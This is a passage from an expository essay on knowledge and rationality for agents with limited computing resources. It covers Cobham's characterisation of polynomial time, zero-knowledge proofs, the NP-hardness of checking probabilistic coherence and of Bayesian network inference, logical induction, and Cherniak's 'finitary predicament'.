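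1. Every constant function is efficiently computable, and so is every function that is zero for all but finitely many inputs.
2. If f and g are efficiently computable, so is the function that returns the pair of f(x) and g(x), coded as a single number.
3. If f and g are efficiently computable, so is f(g(x)).
4. Addition and multiplication are efficiently computable. So are finding |x|, recovering either member of a pair, reading or flipping any one binary digit of x, and the "smash function", which turns x into 2 to the power |x|².
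5. Suppose f is efficiently computable and f(x) never has more digits than x. Then it is also efficient to apply f to x repeatedly, once for each time that a second number k can be halved, rounding down, before it reaches 1.

Axiom 5 contributes the most, because it lets us apply a function f repeatedly, once for each time we can halve k before reaching 1. If k is 8, we can halve it three times, so the result is f(f(f(x))). The smash function allows more repetitions. If x has n digits, smashing it with itself gives a number that we can halve n² times, and smashing that number with itself gives one that we can halve about n⁴ times. We can therefore repeat a step any polynomial number of times, but not exponentially many times.

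The condition on the length of f(x) keeps the numbers from growing too quickly. Squaring roughly doubles the number of digits, so without the condition, sixty squarings would turn a ten-digit number into one with more than 10¹⁹ digits. Axiom 4 omits exponentiation for the same reason.

The theorem is that the functions we can build from these axioms are exactly those that a Turing machine can compute in polynomial time. One half of the proof checks that each axiom, applied to polynomial-time functions, yields only polynomial-time functions. For the other half, we code the machine's tape, state and head position as one number. A single step of the machine is then a simple function of that number, and axiom 5 repeats it as often as necessary. In the 1990s Daniel Leivant, and independently Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook, characterised the same functions without the smash function or the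 length condition, which one might suspect of building polynomial time into the axioms.

An agent whose know-how is closed under the axioms can therefore compute every polynomial-time function and no others. She can multiply, but she can factor large numbers only if factoring is in P, and decide whether an arbitrary formula is satisfiable only if P = NP. She can't work out the winner from an arbitrary position in n by n chess, since P ≠ EXP.

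Aaronson argues that the closure must leave out some functions, because we can list all the definitions that the axioms allow, and no list can include every function from whole numbers to whole numbers. But we can also list all Turing machines, so this argument doesn't explain why the agent lacks functions that are computable but hard.

The explanation lies in what has to stay fixed. Closure under easy inferences leads to omniscience because the chain of inferences can be as long as the theorem requires. A definition built from Cobham's axioms has a fixed length, and the same definition has to work for every input. For any fixed number of letters, say sixty, the agent does have a method that decides which formulas are valid, because a truth table for sixty letters has a fixed number of rows. She just has no single method for all formulas, unless P = NP. (She also counts as a perfect player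 of chess on an ordinary board, which is the familiar objection about problems of a fixed size.)

### Learning a new method

If the agent can already compute every function that is computable in polynomial time, it is hard to see how she could learn a new efficient algorithm. The AKS primality test was published in 2004, but primality testing has always been in P, so an agent with Cobham's closure would have known how to test for primes efficiently in Euclid's time.

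Aaronson replies that she may have a latent ability without knowing it. She may not have thought of a suitable algorithm, or she may have one and not realise what it computes. He admits that we would then need an account of how people can know things about algorithms without being omniscient about them. He still counts this as progress, because we can already explain some kinds of ignorance. For example, you may be unable to find the factors of a large number because no fast method exists, rather than because you have overlooked one.

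His second possibility, that someone may have an algorithm without realising what it can do, is real. In 1973 Levin described a procedure that runs all possible programs, giving each a share of the running time, and checks their outputs. To factor a number, it checks whether an output is a list of primes whose product is that number. If some program factors in polynomial time, Levin's procedure does too, because that program always gets the same fraction of the running time. However, a program 1,000 bits long gets only about one step in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

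So if factoring is in P, everyone who understands Levin's procedure already has a polynomial-time method for it. But we wouldn't say they know how to factor. They don't know that the method takes polynomial time, and with a slowdown of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, it would be useless to them even if they did. Having a method that is efficient in the complexity theorist's sense is therefore not enough for knowing how to solve a problem.

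### Which family a question belongs to

The question "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs to the family "Is N composite?", which most people find very hard for large N. It also belongs to the family "Is N, which ends in 0, composite?", which anyone can answer. We expect a person to know the answer if she notices the final 0, and perhaps not otherwise. Aaronson concludes that whether she knows the answer depends on whether she has a fast method for some family of questions and recognises that this question belongs to it.

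Stalnaker's number, 1591, shows how much the use of a fast method depends on recognising where it applies. In the 1640s Pierre de Fermat described a way to factor numbers by writing them as a difference of two squares. We take the first square that is at least as large as the number and subtract the number from it. For 1591, that square is 1600 and the difference is 9, which is also a square. So 1591 is 40² − 3², or (40 + 3)(40 − 3). The method is quick whenever the two factors are close together, and it reverses the trick for multiplying 43 by 37. The person who used that trick had a fast method for factoring a family of numbers that includes 1591, but she didn't recognise 1591 as a member of that family.

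Aaronson's condition also has to exclude families that are too small. If a family can have a single member, a program that prints "43 and 37" is a fast method for factoring 1591, and anyone who can write down two numbers has such a program. But if we rule out single-member families, we also rule out whatever people know only because they memorised it, such as the year of a particular battle. Presumably we want to count the memorised date as knowledge, but not the lucky program's output. The two are equally fast to produce, so we have to distinguish them in some other way, for instance by asking how the person got the answer.

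Aaronson doesn't think complexity theory has come close to a satisfying formal account of knowledge, and he isn't sure one is possible. He regards Cobham's axioms as the solution to a limiting case, in which the questions grow without bound. He compares this to gravitational entropy, which physicists understand poorly in general but better for black holes.

### What cryptographers mean by knowing and learning

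Cryptographers need to define when a person or a program knows a secret. Having the answer to one question isn't enough, for the reasons just given, and philosophers haven't agreed on a definition. In the 1980s, cryptographers developed their own definitions, which use efficient methods in a different way.

Two networks are *isomorphic* if we can rename the members of one so that it becomes the other. Suppose that Petra claims to know a renaming that turns network G into network H. She wants to convince a sceptic without revealing it, and they proceed as follows:

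1. Petra renames the members of G at random and shows the sceptic the resulting network, K.
2. The sceptic tosses a coin and asks her either how to get from G to K or how to get from H to K.
3. Petra answers, and the sceptic checks the answer.

If Petra knows the renaming, she can answer either question. If she could answer only one of them, she would fail half the time, and her chance of passing all twenty rounds would be less than one in a million.

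If we could return Petra to the moment after she showed K and ask her the other question, her two answers would together take us from G to K and from K to H, which gives the renaming she claimed to know. Cryptographers call this *extracting* the secret. By their definition, a person knows a secret if some efficient procedure could obtain it by repeatedly rewinding and questioning her in this way. Nobody can rewind a human being, but the definition only requires that the procedure would produce the secret if we could.

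The sceptic learns nothing about the renaming. He could have written out the whole exchange alone, by tossing the coin first and then making K from whichever network the coin chose. Exchanges forged this way occur with exactly the same probabilities as real ones. Talking to Petra therefore doesn't let him work out anything he couldn't have worked out without her. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced this definition of learning nothing in 1985, and a proof that satisfies it is called a *zero-knowledge proof*.

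Showing that two networks are *not* isomorphic seems harder, because there is no renaming to know. With 10,000 members, there are so many possible renamings that their number has more than 35,000 digits. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for a wizard, Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, to convince a distrustful King Arthur, who has only an ordinary amount. In each round:

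1. Arthur secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H, renames its members at random and sends the result, K, to Merlin.
2. Merlin says whether K came from G or from H.

If the networks are not isomorphic, K is isomorphic to only one of them, and Merlin can always find out which. If they are isomorphic, a random renaming of G looks exactly like a random renaming of H, so K contains no information about the coin and Merlin has to guess. He is right with probability 1/2 in one round and 1/2ᵏ in all k rounds. After a hundred rounds, the chance that he has fooled Arthur is less than one in 10³⁰. This assumes that Merlin can't see the coin.

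Merlin only ever tells Arthur which network he started from, and Arthur knew that already. So Arthur could have written Merlin's answers himself, and by the simulation test he learns nothing from them. He can't even convince Lancelot afterwards, because a list of correct answers is just what he would have forged. (Arthur must follow the rules for this to hold. If he sends a network whose origin he doesn't know, Merlin's reply may be news to him. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson also gave a more elaborate version that prevents this.)

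The same three proved that, if a certain kind of encryption is secure, every statement with an ordinary mathematical proof has a zero-knowledge proof of comparable length. In 2011 Aaronson gave the example of someone who has proved the Riemann hypothesis and is afraid that the experts will steal the credit. She could convince them that she has a proof without showing it to them. Alpöge instead published everything, and within a day dozens of people had compiled his code and confirmed that it works. Unlike people convinced by a zero-knowledge proof, they can pass the proof on to others.

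The extraction test clearly settles the large-number version of Stalnaker's puzzle. Suppose a person can multiply but can't factor, and we want to get the factors of a 400-digit number from her. We could ask her to check one candidate pair after another, but that would be no faster than trial division, so by this test she doesn't know the factors.

The test's procedure may do some of the computing itself, so if an answer is easy enough, the procedure can compute all of it without using the person. The odd result is that everyone, and even an inanimate object, counts as knowing the factors of 1591. This isn't a problem for cryptographers, who only care about secrets that are hard to compute. As a general account of knowledge, though, the definition implies that we know everything that is easy to compute, much as Cobham's closure does.

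### Knowing how and knowing that

Arthur does learn from Merlin that the two networks are not isomorphic. The definition of zero knowledge explicitly allows this, since it requires only that he learn nothing *beyond* the truth of the statement. So he comes to know that the statement is true, but gains no method for comparing other networks and no means of persuading anyone else. If all knowledge consisted in having methods for families of questions, it would be hard to say what he has gained.

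Aaronson suggests that knowing how is more fundamental than knowing that, and philosophers have long disagreed about this. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something isn't a matter of knowing truths about it. If a person could reason well only by first consulting a truth about good reasoning, she would have to consult it well, which would take a further truth, and so on without end. At some point she must be able to reason well without consulting a truth first. Levesque's example of the person who learns to add from a pamphlet fits this view.

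In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposite view. They argued that a person knows how to do something if she knows that a particular way is a way to do it. She must also think of that way practically, so reading a manual about swimming isn't enough. If they are right, knowing how is a kind of knowing that, and Aaronson can't explain knowing that in terms of knowing how without going in a circle.

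The cases above give Stanley and Williamson some support. A person who looks at 432,150 without noticing the final 0 has a fast method and fails to see that it applies. If Cramér's conjecture is true, number theorists have a polynomial-time search for the next prime and don't know that it runs in polynomial time. In both cases, people have the method but don't know a fact about it. A follower of Ryle can answer that noticing a final 0 is itself a skill. That seems right about the 0 but is less convincing about the search for primes, where mathematicians can already carry out every step and lack only a theorem.

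Efficiency does little to explain how we know single facts. Suppose a woman saw this morning that the bridge on her usual road is closed. She can recall this in a second, but she could recall a false memory just as quickly, so the speed doesn't make it knowledge. Whether she knows it depends on conditions epistemologists have long discussed, such as whether the belief is true and whether she got it from a reliable source.

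Stalnaker had a related worry about defining knowledge by the questions a person can answer. He wanted to describe what people know even when nobody asks. The woman's knowledge that the bridge is closed also explains why she turns off before the river, though nobody has asked her.

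## Probabilistic coherence and the cost of Bayesian reasoning

A woman who saw this morning that a bridge was closed may still allow a small chance that it has since reopened. Bayesian theories of rationality represent beliefs like hers as numbers between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). At any one time, these degrees of belief should be *coherent*, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Every logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible statements is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Over time, she should update her beliefs by *conditioning*. When she learns that E is true, her new probability for a hypothesis H should be her old probability for "H and E" divided by her old probability for E.

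With three dinner guests, this takes a few minutes. Suppose the host starts by giving probability 1/8 to each of the eight combinations of Anna, Boris and Clara coming or not. She then learns the three conditions from the earlier example, which leave only two combinations. She raises the probability of each to 1/2. Clara comes in one of the two, so her chance of coming is 1/2.

If every combination of truth values for n propositions is possible, there are 2ⁿ cases that need probabilities. For sixty guests, that is more than a billion billion numbers. In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman argued from this growth that people can't do much conditioning. If the host assumed that the guests' decisions were probabilistically independent, sixty numbers would determine all the others. But she can't keep that assumption once she learns that Anna brings Clara. Even when she has enough numbers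 to determine a probability, she may still be unable to calculate it.

### Testing degrees of belief for coherence

Suppose the host gives probability 0.8 to Anna's coming, 0.3 to Clara's coming, and 0.6 to "if Anna comes, so does Clara". (The numbers are from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who posed the general problem in 1986.) The probability that Anna comes without Clara must then be at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The conditional is false whenever that happens, so its probability can be at most 0.5. Since the host gave it 0.6, her three numbers are incoherent, though none of them looks odd alone.

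In *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) worked out how hard it is to detect this in general. They considered a list of statements like the brackets of the dinner formula, with a probability for each. The problem is to decide whether we can spread a total probability of 1 over the 2ⁿ valuations so that every statement gets its listed probability. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. It is at least as hard as SAT, because if every listed probability is 1, the problem is just to decide whether some valuation makes all the statements true.

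The problem belongs to NP, though this is less obvious because a certificate might seem to need all 2ⁿ valuations. If some probability distribution over valuations matches the degrees of belief in m statements, then so does one that assigns positive probability to at most m + 1 valuations. We can therefore show that 200 degrees of belief are coherent by listing at most 201 valuations and their probabilities, although finding such a list may be hard.

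Degrees of belief can also be harder to check than certainties. If no statement has more than two items, ordinary satisfiability is in P, yet Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that testing coherence is still NP-complete. They used the problem of colouring the points of a network red, green and blue so that no two linked points match, which is NP-complete:

1. For each point, give probability 1/3 to "it is red", 1/3 to "it is green" and 1/3 to "it is blue".
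2. Give probability 1 to the statements that no point has two colours and that no two linked points share one.
3. If these numbers are coherent, each point's three colours never overlap and together use up all the probability. So every valuation with a positive probability is a correct colouring.
4. Conversely, given one correct colouring, we can turn red into green, green into blue and blue into red. Doing this twice gives three correct colourings. If each has probability 1/3, every point is red in exactly one of them, and all the numbers come out right.

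These theorems concern a person who already has a list of probabilities and wants to know whether they are coherent. She can be coherent without running this test. For example, a host could assume that everyone is coming and give probability 1 to every formula that is then true and 0 to the rest. Her probabilities would be coherent, and she could find any of them with one pass through the formula. But she would be certain of things for which she has no evidence. The difficulty comes from combining coherence with the degrees of belief that her evidence supports.

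### Inference in Bayesian networks

In the 1980s Judea Pearl and others developed *Bayesian networks*, a compact way to describe such degrees of belief. In a Bayesian network, each variable has arrows coming from the variables that directly influence it, called its *parents*, and a table of its probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. If a network has sixty yes-or-no variables and none has more than three parents, each table has at most eight rows, so 480 numbers are enough to fix the probabilities of all 2⁶⁰ cases. Solomon Shimony's *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994) notes that such networks often reduce the size of the description from exponential to linear in the number of variables.

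The computation doesn't shrink with it. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that *inference*, finding the probability of one variable given the values of some others, is NP-hard. We can see why by turning a formula into a network. Each letter becomes a variable that is true with probability 1/2, each bracket becomes a variable that is true when the bracket is, and a chain of further variables records whether all the brackets so far are true. The probability that the last variable is true is the fraction of valuations that satisfy the formula. For the dinner formula it is 2/8, or 1/4. For any formula, it is above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a fast method for exact inference would also solve SAT quickly.

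An estimate would be good enough for most purposes. Without evidence, estimates are easy to get. We can toss the coins, fill in the rest of the network, and repeat. After 10,000 runs, the fraction in which the last variable is true will usually be within one percentage point of its probability. The Princeton page *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes more generally that, on standard assumptions, some distributions are easy to sample from although nobody can compute their probabilities efficiently.

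Evidence makes sampling much harder. Suppose the host wants Clara's probability given that all her conditions hold. She has to discard every run in which a condition fails. If only one combination of the sixty guests meets the conditions, she can expect to need about 2⁶⁰ runs to get one she can keep.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating a probability given evidence to within any fixed margin below 1/2 is NP-hard in general. Always answering 0.5 guarantees a margin of exactly 1/2, so it is NP-hard to guarantee any smaller fixed margin than that constant answer does.

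The proof uses the estimates to find a satisfying valuation. Given that the whole dinner formula is true, the probability that Anna comes is 1/2, so its estimate may fall on either side of 1/2. If it is above 1/2, we assume that Anna comes. Boris's probability is then 0, so any estimate with an error below 1/2 must be below 1/2, and we leave him out. Clara's probability is now 1, so her estimate must be above 1/2, and we include her. This gives the valuation in which Anna and Clara come without Boris. The same steps work for every satisfiable formula, because with estimates this accurate we never choose a value whose probability is zero. So if the final valuation doesn't satisfy a formula, no valuation does.

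Randomised methods don't help either, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised method. But the proof depends on tables that contain certainties, such as "if the bracket is false, the next variable is false". In 1997 Dagum and Luby gave a method that is provably fast if no probability in the tables is close to 0 or 1 and there are only a few pieces of evidence.

### Whether the mind could approximate

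Many cognitive scientists explain vision, language learning and our understanding of other people by supposing that the mind does Bayesian inference. They generally accept that exact inference is intractable, but reply that the mind approximates it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011) that this reply is not enough.

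Their example is the problem of finding the *most probable explanation*, which is the assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of hypotheses that has the highest probability given some observations. A doctor faces this problem when she asks which combination of diseases best accounts for a patient's symptoms. The problem is NP-hard, and so is finding an assignment whose probability is close to the highest, or one whose probability is at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1. A theory that says the mind finds a nearly best explanation, rather than the best one, therefore still assigns it an intractable task.

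Modellers can object that their approximate methods run quickly and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues accept that this is true for some inputs. In their view, the theory covers every possible network but the methods work only on some, so the theorist should identify those networks and restrict the theory to them. This is a fair demand, but it is not evidence that people's approximations fail, because the theorems are about the worst case and the networks in people's heads may never be close to it.

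They also give an example of a restriction that works. Suppose the variables form a chain, in which each influences only the next. We can find the probability of the last by working out the probability of the second from that of the first, the third from the second, and so on. Each link takes a few multiplications, so a thousand variables take a few thousand steps, although they have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of values. A similar method works for any network shaped like a tree. Georgakopoulos and colleagues had found that their problem becomes easy in a comparable case, where each statement has at most two items and the links between the letters form a tree.

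*Treewidth* measures how far a network is from being a tree. Roughly, a network has treewidth w if we can cover it with overlapping clusters of at most w + 1 variables, arranged in a tree, and no smaller size limit would work. Exact inference takes about 2ʷ⁺¹ steps per cluster. For a thousand yes-or-no variables, that is about 64,000 steps in total if the treewidth is 5, but more than two billion billion for a single cluster if the treewidth is 60.

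So the mind wouldn't need to approximate on networks of low treewidth. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, adds that the number of values each variable can take must also be limited, and that much less is known about when approximation is tractable. A network that is easy for exact methods is also easy to approximate, but for the problem of finding the best explanation, Kwisthout (2015) said it was unclear whether approximation could also be feasible under other conditions.

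Low treewidth may even be necessary for efficient exact inference. Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag argued in 2010 that no general method could be efficient on networks of high treewidth, but their proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes that hypothesis, so the argument now needs another premise. Inference in general is still NP-hard, since that result does not depend on the hypothesis.

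Whether people's beliefs have low treewidth is an empirical question. Before we measure treewidth, we have to link any two parents of the same variable, because evidence about an effect connects its causes. For example, if we know the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely. A fever with 30 possible direct causes therefore gives a treewidth of at least 30. Low treewidth is plausible for some specialised tasks, but less so for the Bayesian ideal in epistemology, which covers everything a person believes. News of a strike can change what someone thinks about her train, her bank and her brother's mood, and it is hard to see how to divide beliefs connected in this way into small clusters.

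### The probability of a digit of π

A host with unlimited time could follow the Bayesian rules for her guests, but she could not follow them and also have reasonable doubts about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer that is about to print something. We may be uncertain what it will print because we didn't see its input, in which case we need an observation. Or we may know everything about the program and the input but not have done the calculation, perhaps because the answer depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. In that case we can find out just by thinking.

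The laws of probability rule out the second kind of uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, then "the digit is a 7" follows from the definition of π and ordinary arithmetic, so it is true in every possible case. A coherent reasoner can't give a statement a lower probability than anything it follows from, so she must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the axioms of mathematics settle whether P ≠ NP, Scott Aaronson's 96 per cent confidence that P ≠ NP breaks the same rule, because a coherent reasoner who accepted those axioms would be certain of the answer.

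The usual defence of coherence, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, is based on betting. Suppose that a person's probability for a statement is the price at which she will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. If her probabilities are incoherent, a bookmaker can choose a set of tickets on which she loses money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set a *Dutch book*. A bookmaker can make one against the host in Nilsson's example. Her price of 80 cents for a ticket on Anna is too low or too high only relative to her other prices, so the bookmaker can profit from the mismatch without knowing who will come.

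Suppose she gives each of the ten possible values of the 87,653rd digit a probability of 10 per cent. A bookmaker who has computed the digit buys the ticket on the right value from her for 10 cents, and she has to pay out a dollar. Since the digit couldn't have been different, she loses 90 cents in every possible case. This meets the definition of a Dutch book, and she can avoid it only by being certain of the right digit.

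Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that the bookmaker can beat the bettor just by knowing a logical fact that she doesn't. We wouldn't call a person irrational for losing a bet on a horse race to someone who had already seen the result. A bookmaker who has computed the digit has a similar advantage, but the definition counts the bettor's loss as irrational because it depends only on what is logically possible, not on what she could find out.

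### Hacking, Garber and Gaifman

Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 to replace logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. Someone can know p, and know that p implies q, and still not know q because she has never put the two together. Until she does, Hacking allows her to give q a lower probability than p. A sure loss would then count against her only if she could have foreseen it from what she knew, so a sure loss to a bookmaker who has computed the digit would not. But as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, the proposal specifies only when she must revise her probabilities, not which ones to have before anyone has found a proof. She may give each digit a probability of 10 per cent, but she may also give 7 a probability of 91 per cent and each of the others 1 per cent.

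Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal began from a puzzle that Clark Glymour had raised in 1980. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity gives the right figure, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But if they were already certain of the evidence E, conditioning on it leaves the probability of the theory H unchanged, because the probability of "H and E" divided by the probability of E, which is 1, equals the probability of H.

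Garber answered that the physicists had instead learned that the theory *implies* the evidence. He added sentences of the form "H implies E" to the language and treated them as unanalysed statements, so a coherent person can be uncertain about them. Suppose she gives general relativity a probability of 0.2, "relativity implies the figure for Mercury" 0.3, and both together 0.15. When she learns of the implication, her probability for relativity rises to 0.15/0.3, or 0.5.

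Garber's proposal explains how a calculation can be evidence for a theory. His reasoner can doubt whether relativity implies the figure for Mercury, but she still has to be certain of every truth of propositional logic, including formulas with two hundred sentence letters, even though testing validity is coNP-complete. The proposal also allows prior probabilities that would make her less confident in the theory when she learned of the implication, so it doesn't explain why physicists were right to become more confident.

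In 2004, Haim Gaifman proposed that a person need only assign coherent probabilities to a small stock of sentences, respecting the deductions that she can carry out within that stock. Suppose she is unsure of a digit that a long calculation would settle. Her stock contains "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on up to 9, and the statement that exactly one of these is true. Her ten probabilities must add up to 1, so she can assign 10 per cent to each. The calculation goes through sentences outside the stock, so it imposes no constraint on her. If she starts it, she adds sentences to the stock and her probabilities may have to change. The stock has to stay small or have a simple structure, because checking a long list of probabilities for coherence is intractable unless P = NP.

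### Why 10 per cent

In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) considers the digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰, which no one could compute by known methods because they take at least about 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Most people would say that 10 per cent is the right probability for each possible digit, and not just a permissible one. If we learned only that the digit is odd, it would be natural to give 1/5 to each of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

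To explain such judgements, MacFie compares methods for assigning probabilities instead of single probabilities. For one question taken alone, the best method is a program that prints the correct answer with probability 1, like the lucky program that prints "43 and 37". So we have to take a family of questions, such as the digits in many positions. We can score each method by how far its probabilities are from the truth, for example by squaring the errors, and look for the lowest average score among methods that run in polynomial time. If no such method can predict the digits, and each value turns up a tenth of the time, giving 10 per cent to every value will be hard to improve on.

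Scoring a method by its average result matters here. If we scored it by its worst result, the best policy for any problem it couldn't solve exactly would be to give every statement a probability of 1/2, the same uninformative answer that sets the limit in Dagum and Luby's theorem.

On this account, the right probability depends on how much computing a person has done. Suppose she is given a number with a hundred digits. About 1 in 230 such numbers is prime. If she sees that the last digit is odd, the chance that the number is prime rises to about 1 in 115. After she checks that neither 3 nor 5 divides it, the chance is about 1 in 61. Each step is a short calculation about a fixed number, and if she were fully coherent, she could learn nothing from any of them.

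MacFie admits that some choices remain subjective, above all the choice of the family. Kurt Gödel gave as an example the statement that, for every n, the digits of π between the nth and the n²th are not all zeros. He thought its probability approaches 1 as we check it for larger n. George Boolos asked in reply how large n must be before the probability passes 0.999. The answer depends on which other statements we group Gödel's statement with, and the mathematics of π does not determine that choice.

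### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues return to betting, but limit the computation available to the bookmaker as well as the reasoner. Each day the reasoner sets a price for a ticket on every sentence of, say, arithmetic, and has to buy and sell at that price, while a slow procedure lists theorems one after another. The bookmakers, here called *traders*, are programs. On day n a trader produces a strategy for buying and selling based on the prices so far, and it is *efficiently computable* if the number of steps this takes is bounded by a polynomial in n.

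A trader may hold tickets on sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted, so we value its holdings under every assignment of truth values that is consistent, in propositional logic, with the theorems published so far. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above, which means it can make any amount of money while risking only a fixed sum. A reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficiently computable trader exploits her.

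Suppose she always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one ticket a day. Before the theorem is published, the trader risks 50 cents on each ticket. Afterwards, each ticket earns a certain 50 cents, so the total grows without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. If "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is, a trader can buy ten tickets on φ at 20 cents each and ten on ψ at 30 cents each. The trader then pays $5 for tickets that are worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment.

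A reasoner fails the criterion only if some efficient trader has a method for winning from her without limit. Losing a bet on one digit of π to someone who has computed it doesn't make her fail it, though that loss would count against her under the standard Dutch book argument.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable reasoner can satisfy the criterion, whatever the axioms. They also proved that any reasoner who satisfies it has several other desirable properties, usually by describing a trader who would exploit a reasoner without them. For example, the reasoner's price for any sentence must eventually settle down. If it rose above 60 cents and fell below 40 cents again and again, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The prices she approaches in the long run are also coherent. Coherence in the long run is the most one could ask for, because no program can compute coherent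 probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic. Such a program would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, and logicians have shown that no program can do this.

The more surprising results are about sentences she hasn't had time to check. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms don't prove that it does so for every input. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, though proving it may take far longer than n days. Her price for the nth sentence on day n still approaches $1 as n grows. She learns the pattern from the cases already settled, as the mathematician G. H. Hardy might have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

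Similarly, suppose she prices the sentences "the digit of π in this position is a 7" for a series of positions that grows too fast for her to compute the digits in time. If no efficient method, even one that uses her own prices, can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common than one in ten, then her price on day n for the nth sentence approaches 10 cents. Her prices for the ten possible values of the digit also approach a total of $1.

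Logical induction does less to fulfil Gödel's hope about the zeros in π. If the axioms don't prove a sentence, the probability a logical inductor assigns to it converges to a value below 1. So if Gödel's statement is true but unprovable, the inductor can check it for every n, one after another, and never approach certainty. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable, because no computable procedure can both be coherent in the long run and become certain of every true generalisation as it checks the instances.

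### Why the algorithm is not feasible

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm for setting the prices has two parts. The first lists all the efficient traders, limits each one's budget, and combines them into one trader. This combined trader gives less weight to those further down the list and adds one more each day. The second part looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, so its total gain over all days is less than a dollar.

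Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if traders change their orders continuously as prices change. But the algorithm finds them by brute force, going through possible lists of prices one by one and checking each list against every assignment of truth values to the sentences the combined trader is betting on. With 60 sentences, there are 2⁶⁰ assignments to check for each list. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call the algorithm's running time "abysmal".

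A better algorithm could save some of this work, but none can satisfy the criterion in polynomial time. Suppose a reasoner could compute its prices for day n in time polynomial in n. For each n, there is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader could compute that price in advance and so know whether the sentence is true. If it is true, the trader pays less than 50 cents for a ticket that will pay $1. If it is false, the trader gets at least 50 cents for a ticket that will pay nothing. By waiting for each bet to settle before making the next, the trader would exploit the reasoner. (The rule that traders must respond smoothly to prices doesn't prevent this, because this trader calculates the price independently instead of reacting to the market.) A logical inductor therefore always needs more computing power than the traders it has to withstand.

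We could limit the traders further, for instance to programs that run in linear time. The reasoner would then need less computing power, but she would also learn fewer patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a small collection of simple traders might give a practical method in a narrow subject, and they leave that experiment to others.

There is also no computable limit on how long the learning takes. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin, the day by which the sentence's price must come within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. The price of a non-theorem settles below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. We could then decide which sentences are theorems by searching for a proof while watching for a missed deadline, but no program can decide this for arithmetic.

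A logical inductor's long-run guarantees do not help a person decide what probability to give a particular digit today. We could change its prices on the first billion days to anything, and it would still satisfy the criterion, because no trader can make unlimited money in a limited time. The criterion shows that uncertainty about mathematics can have rules of its own, and that a reasoner can follow them without being omniscient, but those rules constrain only an endless sequence of judgements.

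A logical inductor also does not choose what to think about, so it cannot direct its effort towards a conjecture that matters to a decision. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach to an agent that must make choices, such as whether to accept a bet on a remote digit of π. Each hypothesis recommends a choice and predicts its reward. The agent must keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and follow those that deliver the rewards they predict. They proved that such an agent learns to value a bet on unpredictable digits at its average payoff, though again only in the long run.

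## Whether an intractable standard can be a standard of rationality

A logical inductor becomes coherent only in the long run. Many philosophers hold that a person's beliefs ought to be consistent now, and some add that she ought to believe whatever follows from them. The main argument against these standards is short:

1. A reasoner ought to meet a standard only if she can meet it.
2. No reasoner with feasible resources can keep her beliefs consistent and closed under logical consequence.
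3. So it is not true that such a reasoner ought to keep them consistent and closed.

The first premise comes from ethics, where the slogan is "ought implies can". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives an example in which a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground and Beth is standing nearby. She can't lift the truck, so most people would say she has no duty to, though she may have a duty to phone for help.

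Cherniak (1981) argued in *Minimal Rationality* that we can't require anyone to make an inference that would take a human being longer than the universe will last. He called our situation the "finitary predicament", meaning that we have fixed limits on our cognitive capacities and time. A creature with the resources of a whole galaxy would be in the same predicament.

### Cherniak's calculation

In his 1986 book, also called *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak estimated how many beliefs an extremely fast machine could test for consistency with a truth table. The machine would check each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, and would run for 20 billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe. It could not finish the table for beliefs built from 138 logically independent propositions.

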